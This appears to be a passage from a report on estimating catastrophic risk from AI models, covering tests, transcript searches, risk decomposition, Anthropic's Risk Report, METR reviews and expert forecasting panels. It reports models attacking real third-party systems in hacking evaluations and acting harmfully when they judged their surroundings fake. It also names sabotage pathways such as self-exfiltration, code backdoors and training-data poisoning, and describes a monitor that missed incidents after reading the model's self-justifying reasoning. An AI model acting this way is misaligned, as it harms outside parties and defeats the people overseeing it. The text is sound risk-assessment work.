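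The incidents of 2026 suggest a third possibility, that a natural tendency can go unnoticed even when the model does not disguise it. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 did not try to hide its actions and discussed them at length in its reasoning. The audits missed the behaviour because it appeared only in circumstances that nobody had set up. AuditBench would not reveal this weakness in audits, because its researchers checked that scenarios they wrote could bring out every planted behaviour.

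Anthropic had nearly noticed the problem before release. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when it cannot finish a task legitimately. The version without these exercises scored slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

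A compromise is to train a model in a way that might plausibly happen by accident and see what it then tends to do. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to cheat on its training tasks, then put it in a simplified imitation of an attack that OpenAI's models had made on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This version attacked in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. Anthropic had not trained it to attack the platform, so its behaviour is closer to a natural tendency than a directly trained one would be. The result also makes the other eight models' clean results more meaningful, because it shows that the scenario can bring out an attack in a model inclined to make one. If a new model attacked at the same 38% rate, the chance of seeing no attacks in ten independent runs would be less than 1%.

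Past assessments also provide data on sensitivity. When a released model turns out to have a dangerous tendency, somebody can check whether the pre-release assessment found it. Each case is a natural trial, and Mythos 5 counts as a miss. This record will be biased towards misses, because a developer that finds a tendency in time usually fixes it before outsiders hear of it. To correct for that, an oversight body would have to require developers to also report the tendencies their assessments caught.

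### Testing on real conversations

Developers can largely avoid the problem of unrealistic tasks by reusing conversations that customers had with an earlier model. They remove that model's last reply and have the new model write a replacement. The share of bad replacements is a forecast of how often the new model will reply badly in use. The conversations contain few signs of a test, because everything before the new model's reply comes from real use.

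OpenAI described evaluations built from such production conversations in December 2025. Its September 2026 safety documentation for GPT-6.1 Sol included forecasts of misaligned behaviour based on simulations of the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI reported there that models showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic, so models sometimes conclude that real work is a simulation.

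That figure is a reason to count misbehaviour in tests even when the model has recognised them. In Anthropic's version of the hacking exercises, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they had said that their surroundings were fake. A model could behave the same way in deployment if it mistook a real task for a simulated one, so a developer shouldn't discard those runs as artefacts of the test. A model that handles ten million tasks a day and wrongly thinks that 0.76% of them are simulated makes that mistake 76,000 times a day. If one in 1,000 of those tasks offered an opening for serious harm and the model took a third of the openings, it would commit about 25 harmful acts a day. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that it is in a simulation.

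Another advantage of production-based forecasts is that the developer can check them within weeks of release by applying the same classifier to the new model's real traffic. If the developer forecasts 20 cases of some deception per 100,000 conversations and then observes 60, the forecast was too low by a factor of three. Such ratios, collected for many behaviours and several models, would give an assessor a measured correction from the test rate to the rate in use, which the other methods in this section don't provide.

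The measured failure rates in the test and in real traffic can match even when both are wrong. If the classifier misses four failures in five, it will do so in both settings, and each measured rate will be a fifth of the true rate. People therefore need to check a sample from the test and a sample from real traffic.

Agents are also harder to test this way than chatbots. Once a new model does something the old one did not, the record no longer contains the responses of the files, websites or people involved, so another model has to invent them and the test becomes a simulation again. Anthropic had a related problem when it replayed its incidents with newer models. It warns that a single turn taken after another model's actions does not reliably show what a model would do if it had handled the task from the start.

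Conversations with past users also can't represent uses that only a new model makes possible. Because the rule of three still applies, the evidence is strongest for common and fairly mild behaviours.

### Searching the records

A developer can also look for dangerous behaviour that has already happened. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents. To publish quickly, it had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts in which models had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR's independent review. It contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system in January.

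Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including all those from its in-house team of attackers, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and records of training. The first stage picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed these in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

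Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, and three in the first 141,000 is one in 47,000. Neither figure measures how often Claude attacks outsiders when it has the opportunity. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave it none, and adding more like them would lower the rate without any change in the model. In replays of situations that did give it an opportunity, Mythos 5 went ahead with the attack most of the time. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that it did so in 83% of Anthropic's own replays of the AISI incident, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The search mainly shows that such situations had been rare, and the developer would have to show separately that they will stay rare in deployment.

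The search can also miss incidents. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but that result is compatible with a search that catches only 47% of them. Even that figure is generous, because Anthropic knew about all four when it designed the search. When Anthropic tested one of its routine monitors on the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the whole environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A reviewer that reads the model's reasoning may therefore overlook the incidents in which the model has convinced itself that its actions are justified.

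An outside evaluator could measure the search's sensitivity at modest cost by hiding 100 fabricated incidents among the transcripts before the search begins. To make them realistic, the evaluator could replay the known incidents and continue them with different targets and methods. If the search found 90 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity to incidents of that kind would be about 82% to 95%.

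## Combining the parts into a probability of catastrophe

An accurate rate of dangerous acts is still not a probability of catastrophe. Most harmful attempts by a model would fail or do limited damage, and an oversight body mainly fears the few that would not. To estimate their probability, an assessor usually breaks the route to catastrophe into steps. For sabotage, the model must have a harmful tendency, the tendency must lead to an attempt, the attempt must get past the safeguards, and severe harm must follow. The chain rule of probability combines the steps:

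P(catastrophe) = P(tendency) × P(attempt, given the tendency) × P(not stopped, given the attempt) × P(severe harm, given that nobody stopped it)

Each probability after the first assumes that every earlier step has happened. Suppose an assessor gives a 5% chance that the model has the tendency, a 40% chance that it then makes an attempt within a year, a 20% chance that the safeguards fail, and a 10% chance that severe harm follows. Multiplying these gives a 0.04% chance of catastrophe, or one in 2,500. Audits and behavioural tests provide evidence for the first two numbers, and trials of the safeguards provide evidence for the third. The last is mostly judgement, because no model's sabotage has yet caused a catastrophe.

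### Trees and networks

Safety engineers draw such chains as diagrams. An event tree starts from a first event, such as an attempt at sabotage, and branches forward through everything that could happen next. A fault tree starts from the catastrophe and works backwards to its causes. Where several things must all go wrong, the engineer applies the chain rule, multiplying the probability of the first by the probability of each later one given those before it. Where any one of them would be enough, and they are independent, the formula is

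P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

With eight independent routes to catastrophe at 0.1% each, the total is about 0.8%.

A Bayesian network is more flexible. Each uncertain fact gets a node, arrows run to it from the facts that affect it, and a table gives its probability for every combination of those facts. One fact, such as whether a model can conceal its plans, can therefore affect several steps.

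SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, reviewed these tools in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). Most published risk estimates for AI are capability scores, which the researchers regard as inputs to a risk model rather than its results. They also object that published calculations tend to overlook dependence between the probabilities. They think a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) cannot replace a risk model, because it doesn't try to cover all the scenarios or estimate their likelihood and severity.

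### How Anthropic divides up the risk

Anthropic attempted such a breakdown for its own models in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The part on misalignment mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2, which the company has no plans to release. It considers models that use their access inside an organisation to tamper with its systems or decisions, in ways that make serious harm more likely later. Anthropic names eight pathways:

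1. doing deliberately poor work across much of the company's safety research
2. undermining particular safety projects
3. planting backdoors in code to help future misaligned models
4. poisoning the training data of future models
5. copying itself out of the company and operating on its own
6. running inside the company for a long time without authorisation
7. undermining research at other large AI developers
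8. undermining decisions in major governments

Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that remains after safeguards. It divides this into harm through the eight pathways, harm through other routes, and harm from deliberately engineered misalignment. It rates the last two as low. Its argument about other routes is essentially that it thought hard about what could go wrong and found these eight pathways. It argues that engineered misalignment would be difficult to plant undetected and that few people would have a motive to do so.

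The company then splits the harm through the eight pathways by type of misalignment. Known misalignment is any form that Anthropic has reason to think exists, such as breaking rules to finish a difficult task. Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear in a wide range of situations, so Anthropic would expect to see it in training or testing. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each type,

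expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm not prevented

The report argues for most of these factors separately and gives them verbal levels.

| Type of misalignment | Probability that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
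| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, for probability and harm combined | (see left) | Low |

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the split and the products accounting identities. They are true by definition but help only if somebody can measure the factors. Ratings in words make that harder because nobody can multiply them. For example, we can treat the harm factor in the first row as the chance that the misalignment would cause a catastrophe if nothing prevented it. If "high" means 90% and "low" means 1%, the row's product is about one in 11,000. If "low" means 10%, it is about one in 110. Both readings of the table are reasonable, but their results differ by a factor of 100.

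Different probabilities of catastrophe can give the same expected harm. An expected loss of a billion dollars could be a 1% chance of losing 100 billion or a 0.1% chance of losing a trillion. A regulator might treat those two cases very differently, so it would need the probability of each level of harm as well as the expected loss.

The definitions narrow the estimate further. Anthropic's definitions exclude honest mistakes, and thezvi objects that the damage from the recent failures at OpenAI, which led up to the attack on Hugging Face, was mostly incidental to other goals the models were pursuing. The rating therefore doesn't cover every possible AI catastrophe, or even every catastrophe that Anthropic's models might cause. The report covers automated research and chemical and biological weapons in separate parts.

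thezvi also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is the less worrying type, since the context could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. The misconfigured hacking exercises, which no audit had resembled, are a good reason to take this seriously. The report covers events only up to 15 July, and when Anthropic published it in August, the company had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the incident at AISI.

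### Multiplying factors that share a cause

Much of the report depends on its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Anthropic's evidence is that the models are poor at reasoning without writing it down, disguising their actions and choosing when to act. If this claim is wrong, the same capabilities could let a model hide a dangerous tendency from audits and the resulting attempts from safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would then fail too.

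An assessor who estimates each factor separately and multiplies the results ignores the possibility that the factors share a cause. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, a 20% chance that the assessment would miss such a tendency, and a 10% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop an attempt. Multiplying gives 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the model can hide what it is doing. If it can, the assessment and the safeguards are both much more likely to fail. The model is also more likely to have the dangerous tendency, because trainers can't correct behaviour they don't see.

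| | Overall | If the model can hide (10%) | If it can't (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has the tendency | 5% | 30% | 2.2% |
| The assessment would miss it | 20% | 80% | 13.3% |
| The safeguards would fail | 10% | 70% | 3.3% |
| All three | 1.7% | 16.8% | 0.01% |

In each row, the overall figure is the average of the two cases, weighted by 10% and 90%. The first three overall figures match the ones the assessor started with, so the assessor had each factor right. Within each case the three events are independent, so their probabilities can be multiplied. The overall chance of all three is therefore 0.1 × 16.8% + 0.9 × 0.01%, or about 1.7%. That is 17 times the naive answer, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which the model can hide.

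The chain rule gives the same answer if the assessor uses the right conditional probabilities. If the model has the tendency, the chance that it can hide rises from 10% to 60%, and the chance that the assessment would miss the tendency rises from 20% to 53%. If the assessment has also missed the tendency, the chance that the model can hide is 90%, and the chance that the safeguards would fail is 63%. The product of 5%, 53% and 63% is 1.7%. An oversight body should therefore ask a safeguards team how often its system would fail against a dangerous model that has already passed the assessment, rather than against an average model or an average attempt.

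Depending on how the three events are related, the same overall figures could give a chance of all three anywhere from zero to 5%, the probability of the least likely one. An assessor who multiplies the figures picks a point near the bottom of that range. The 1.7% also depends on an invented 10% probability for the hidden condition. With 5% instead, and the same overall figures, the answer falls to about 0.9%, which is still nine times the naive product. Even a crude guess about the shared cause is therefore better than ignoring it.

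Shared causes instead lower the total probability when any one of several events would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Eight independent pathways at 0.1% each give a total of 0.8%, but if all eight would occur together or not at all, the total is 0.1%. Adding the pathways' probabilities is therefore a cautious approximation. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps within a pathway usually underestimates the risk, because the same weakness tends to make several steps more likely.

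The same problem affects evidence. Anthropic offers four arguments that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce misbehaviour, the training these models received, and the alignment assessment. It concludes from two of these arguments that such misalignment is "unlikely", and from the other two only that it is "somewhat unlikely". Four modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose the probability starts at 5% and each argument divides the odds by three, which brings the probability down to about 0.065%. But if there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model could hide well enough to make all four arguments worthless, the result is about 0.6%, nine times higher.

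A similar difficulty affects Anthropic's claim that harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which thezvi disputes. If such misalignment exists, it has already escaped notice in training, testing and use, so safeguards that depend on noticing it will probably fail too. Anthropic concedes part of this in its wording, since it claims less here than for the other two types and relies mainly on the misalignment being unlikely to exist.

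For reversible harm, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would have to make many attempts, and that the company would probably detect at least one and respond. If safeguards have a 20% chance of catching each attempt, they have an 89% chance of catching at least one in ten. But this assumes that each attempt is caught or missed independently. If the model uses the same trick each time, and it either always works or always fails, the chance stays at 20%. Repeated attempts raise the risk of irreversible harm, because a single success is enough. Anthropic therefore argues separately about a model that copies itself out of the company, and thezvi finds that argument unconvincing. thezvi also points out that Anthropic did not notice its models' attacks on real websites until it searched its records after the incidents at OpenAI.

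### From "very low" to "low"

In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues called the risk from Anthropic's models very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic used nearly the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April it also rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low, though higher than for earlier models. In August it raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to low.

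Anthropic attributed the rise to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It said that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that it had chosen the higher rating because it was less certain. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the decision divided senior people at the company. The disagreement became public because Anthropic published a review of the draft by Mythos 5, which had access to internal documents. The review called the text candid and largely faithful, but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports".

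Raising an estimate because the argument behind it might be wrong is sound practice. Suppose an argument gives a probability of one in 10,000, and the assessor is 95% sure that the argument is sound. If it isn't, the assessor would put the risk at 1%. The overall probability is then

0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 1% ≈ 0.06%

This is six times the argument's own figure, and most of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument fails. An incident can therefore raise the estimate even if it did little harm and fits none of the eight pathways, because it shows that the company's methods missed something. The incidents are evidence about how far to trust the argument, so it is hard to separate uncertainty from new evidence in this case, although The Next Web says that the rise reflected only uncertainty.

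The size of the rise is unclear because, as thezvi complains, nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium". He would lean towards "medium". Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. So if "low" means at least one in 1,000 and "very low" means less, the total was at least "low" whatever the company concluded about the eight pathways. This would have been immediately obvious if the ratings had been numerical.

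### Where METR agreed and where it didn't

METR has reviewed several of these reports and has accepted Anthropic's conclusion more often than its reasoning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and future models within a stated scope, posed very low risk. METR accepted that rating but not every argument for it.

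A reviewer may agree with a developer's conclusion for different reasons. The reviewer may have other evidence. For its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used its own estimate of how long a software task the model could complete, early results from unreleased evaluations, and non-public material from Anthropic. A reviewer can also rely heavily on a low prior, as Pan at Redwood Research did. In either case, the oversight body should ask the reviewer for a probability and the reasons behind it, because agreement with the conclusion may otherwise look like support for an argument that the reviewer considers weak.

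METR was more critical of the February 2026 report's section on automated research, which covers the possibility that AI speeds up science and technology, including AI development itself, enough to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models was very low. Anthropic's argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. Such a survey might show whether the model could replace the company's researchers, but that is only one step on the way to catastrophe, and the survey measures it only through the opinions of a few people at one company.

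The misalignment part of the August report received a lighter review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. A review based only on the report can find gaps in its argument but is less able to find facts that the report leaves out.

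METR had much better access when it reviewed the August report's section on automated research, studying internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewing employees. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, the point at which AI's own contribution doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had said that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was much of the reason. METR also said that the public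 report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

These two findings are compatible, because Anthropic treats the threshold as a warning, not as evidence that the danger has arrived. But they affect how long an estimate stays useful. If capabilities improve twice as fast, each number in the chain goes out of date in about half the time, and so does the claim that models can't hide their misbehaviour.

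METR has also made its own assessment instead of reviewing a developer's. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Studying several developers at once makes it easier to see when a reassuring claim depends on one company's practices.

### Models built on numbers

SaferAI built nine quantitative models of how criminals could use AI for cyberattacks. Each model breaks one type of attack into stages and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts and language models acting as experts estimated how these factors change with an AI's scores on hacking benchmarks.

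As a simplified example, suppose 50 criminal groups each make 20 attacks a year, 2% of attacks succeed, and each success costs victims $5 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 60, the attacks per group to 25 and the success rate to 3%, the expected loss rises to $225 million. It more than doubles because the three increases multiply, even though none exceeds 50%.

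Because the inputs are uncertain, SaferAI gives each one a range and uses Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for every factor, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of possible losses. The draws also need to reflect dependence between the factors. If AI makes attacks easier, it may increase both the number of attackers and their success rate, and drawing the two independently would make the worst outcomes look too rare.

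An oversight body can check such a model far more easily than a table of verbal ratings, because it can replace one number, rerun the calculation and see whether the answer changes enough to matter. The method suits cyber misuse because attacks happen every day and leave records, so an assessor can start from real losses and estimate only the change that AI causes. Nobody has comparable records of AI models sabotaging safety research or government decisions. Numbers for those would come almost entirely from judgement, although writing them down would still expose inconsistencies that are hidden in verbal ratings.

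*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes a method for estimating the risk of catastrophes that have no such history. It divides the work between two separate groups. The first writes detailed scenarios of how a catastrophe might unfold and what could prevent it. The second, made up of insurance underwriters, whose job is to estimate the likelihood and cost of losses, then assigns each scenario a probability and an amount of damage. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process repeats.

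Separating the people who write scenarios from the underwriters who estimate their probabilities would help with two biases. People who must defend a probability for every scenario they write may leave out those that sound far-fetched, and people who have spent weeks on a scenario may come to find it too plausible. In Anthropic's report, the same company chose the eight pathways and rated them. Even with separate groups, detailed scenarios could mislead, because each added detail makes a scenario less probable while often making it more convincing. The underwriters would therefore have to estimate the probability of the general type of event as well as the particular scenario. They would also lack the claims data that insurance underwriters learn from, because AI catastrophes have produced no claims.

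### Whether to break the question up at all

Supporters of decomposition prefer it to asking experts directly for the probability of catastrophe because evidence exists for some of the parts, whereas nobody has direct experience of a catastrophe. Decomposition also shows where people disagree. For example, two experts who give totals of 0.1% and 2% may disagree only about whether models can hide their intentions, and more research on that question could then settle most of the dispute.

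Errors in the parts can also partly cancel if they are random, but a consistent bias compounds. Suppose an expert's estimate for each of four steps is typically wrong by a factor of two, in a random direction. The product will typically be wrong by a factor of about four, so decomposition helps if the expert's direct estimate of the total would be wrong by a factor of ten. If the expert instead puts every step at half its true probability, the product is 16 times too low.

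Critics think the bias is common. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls it the multiple-stage fallacy, because dividing almost any event into enough steps makes it look improbable. An assessor who never goes above 80% for any step will give a ten-step event a probability of at most 11%, even if every step is nearly certain. Assessors also tend to forget that each step's probability assumes the earlier steps have happened, which is the error in the worked example. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplied six conditional probabilities to reach about 5% by 2070, but he soon considered that too low and raised his estimate to more than 10%.

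Missing branches also push the total down. In 1978, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people fault trees of the reasons a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed major branches, people should have moved all the missing probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part. thezvi has a similar worry about Anthropic's eight pathways. The company chose them and then worked out how to deal with them, so its success with those eight is weak evidence about a ninth that nobody has thought of.

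Anthropic found that the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) had missed a branch, the platforms on which outside contractors give feedback on models. The filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run there for eleven months, during which about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's later search found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low, and said that the discovery made other unknown gaps of this kind more likely. An assessor can reflect this by adding a separate "other routes" branch and basing its probability on how often earlier reports turned out to have missed something.

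The two approaches work best as checks on each other. Experts can estimate the total before they see the breakdown, then estimate the steps and compare the product with their first answer. If the direct estimate is 2% and the product is 0.1%, averaging them would hide the twentyfold gap, which is the most useful information. The experts should look for a shared cause or a missing route that could explain the gap. If they find neither, they should reconsider whether their first answer was too high.

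## Using expert and machine forecasters where data run out

Some steps in a risk breakdown have no test results or incident records, such as the chance that severe harm follows once a model's sabotage gets past the safeguards. For these, an assessor has to rely on the judgement of experts or AI forecasters, and the quality of their estimates depends heavily on how the assessor asks for them.

### Asking a panel

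Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for getting probabilities from experts. Versions differ, but a regulator could estimate the chance of severe harm from unstopped sabotage like this:

1. Choose a panel of perhaps eight to fifteen people. They should know about different things, such as software security, AI behaviour and the industries at risk, and few should work for the developer.
2. Brief everyone on the same evidence and the exact question, and let them practise on questions with known answers.
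3. Ask each person privately for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best estimate. Starting with the extremes makes people less likely to cling to the first number they think of.
4. Show the panel all the estimates, without names, and the reasons for them, and let members discuss them.
5. Have everyone revise their estimates privately.
6. Combine the final estimates using a rule chosen in advance, and publish the individual estimates as well.

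Experts need to make their first estimates privately because people in a meeting tend to adjust their views towards those of whoever speaks first or is most senior. Sharing reasons helps partly by exposing misunderstandings. If one expert says 30% and another says 1%, the first may be counting any hospital computer failure as severe harm.

The rule for combining estimates can matter as much as the choice of experts. Suppose five experts say 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 20%. The mean is 4.7% and the median is 1%. The mean depends mostly on the fifth expert, while the median would be the same if that expert had said 3%. The regulator can't tell whether the mean or the median is better without knowing why the fifth expert disagrees. That person may have misread the question or know of an attack the others have never heard of.

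In the Delphi method, experts answer questionnaires over several rounds, usually without meeting. Between rounds, they see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons. An organiser can consult hundreds of people this way, but the experts can't question one another, and some may move their answers towards the middle just because most of the other answers are there.

### Giving more weight to better experts

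Delphi studies normally count every expert equally. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer "seed" questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each seed question, an expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert answering 20 questions, about 1 true answer should fall in the lowest interval, 9 in each of the middle two, and 1 in the highest.

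Let sᵢ be the share of true answers that fell in interval i, pᵢ the share that should have, and N the number of questions. Cooke calculates

2N · Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and uses a chi-squared test to find the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is the expert's calibration score. He multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and sets the weights in proportion to the products. Here is an invented panel of three:

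| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| Information score | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Weight | 83% | 16% | 1% |
| Estimated chance of severe harm | 0.5% | 2% | 12% |

The panel's estimate is 4.8% with equal weights and 0.9% with Cooke's weights. Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but they contained the true value only 12 times in 20 instead of the expected 18, so C has almost no influence under Cooke's weights.

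In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 professional studies. They set the weights using most of the seed questions and checked the results on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score in 26 of the studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, while calibration was somewhat worse than with equal weights. An oversight body that is mainly worried about understating a risk should therefore ask for the results under both weightings.

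Nobody has seed questions about AI catastrophes, but evaluators could base some on test results they have not yet published. For example, they could ask each expert how often a new model will cheat in a set of scenarios. The method relies on skill at the seed questions carrying over to the real one, and someone who predicts test results well may have no special insight into whether a planted flaw would shut down a hospital.

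### Two panels from 2025 and 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes more than 330 computer scientists, AI industry experts, economists and policy specialists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. It also has 60 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute surveyed the panel and members of the public about major risks between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and published the medians in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

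The median expert estimate was a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median was 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Experts also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

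| Experts' median chance of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Forecasters explained that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

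The panel also gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models, but someone who read only the headline forecast might think it had come true.

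Medians also hide how far the experts disagree. In the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months of 2022 making forecasts and trying to persuade one another, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, but a quarter of them said 0.25% or less and a quarter said 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them to be persuasive.

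*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 24 AI risks, run between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed every round. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments kept to current practice, and again assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy.

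| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, current practice | With cost-effective efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under current practice, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. If they shared the same causes, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined chance, and they warn that the risks are probably correlated. Some also overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both of the first two rows.

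The 95% confidence interval for the first row's 21.5% runs from 17% to 26%, but it describes only the uncertainty in the average, not how closely the experts agreed. Saeri and colleagues report that individual experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment. More rounds would probably not have resolved these differences.

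The two panels are hard to reconcile. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven event by 2050, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance of one by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability than that to harm from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. Their estimates may be higher partly because the Delphi study also counted gradual and intangible harm, and because it averaged the answers, which gives high estimates more influence than a median does. The experts also chose which risks they were qualified to rate, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. A regulator who quotes either number should say who gave it and what they were asked.

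Even an experienced organiser can get the question wrong. LEAP asked forecasters what share of the panel would eventually pick each progress scenario, but its first report presented the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. A forecaster who was certain that progress would fall on the border between two scenarios might have answered 50% for each. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the report after critics pointed out the problem, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

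### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters. In spring 2026, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting website, had 173 AI systems answer 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus combined the professionals into one team and the ten AI systems that did best on the other questions into another. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the AI team scored −1.25, compared with −20.03 a year earlier. In the summer tournament it scored −0.26, and the difference from the professionals was nowhere near statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

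Adding weak forecasters made the AI team much worse. When Wilson combined all 274 systems in the summer tournament instead of the top ten, the team's score fell to −12.08. This supports Cooke's idea of selecting forecasters by their performance on questions with known answers, at least when their skill varies this much.

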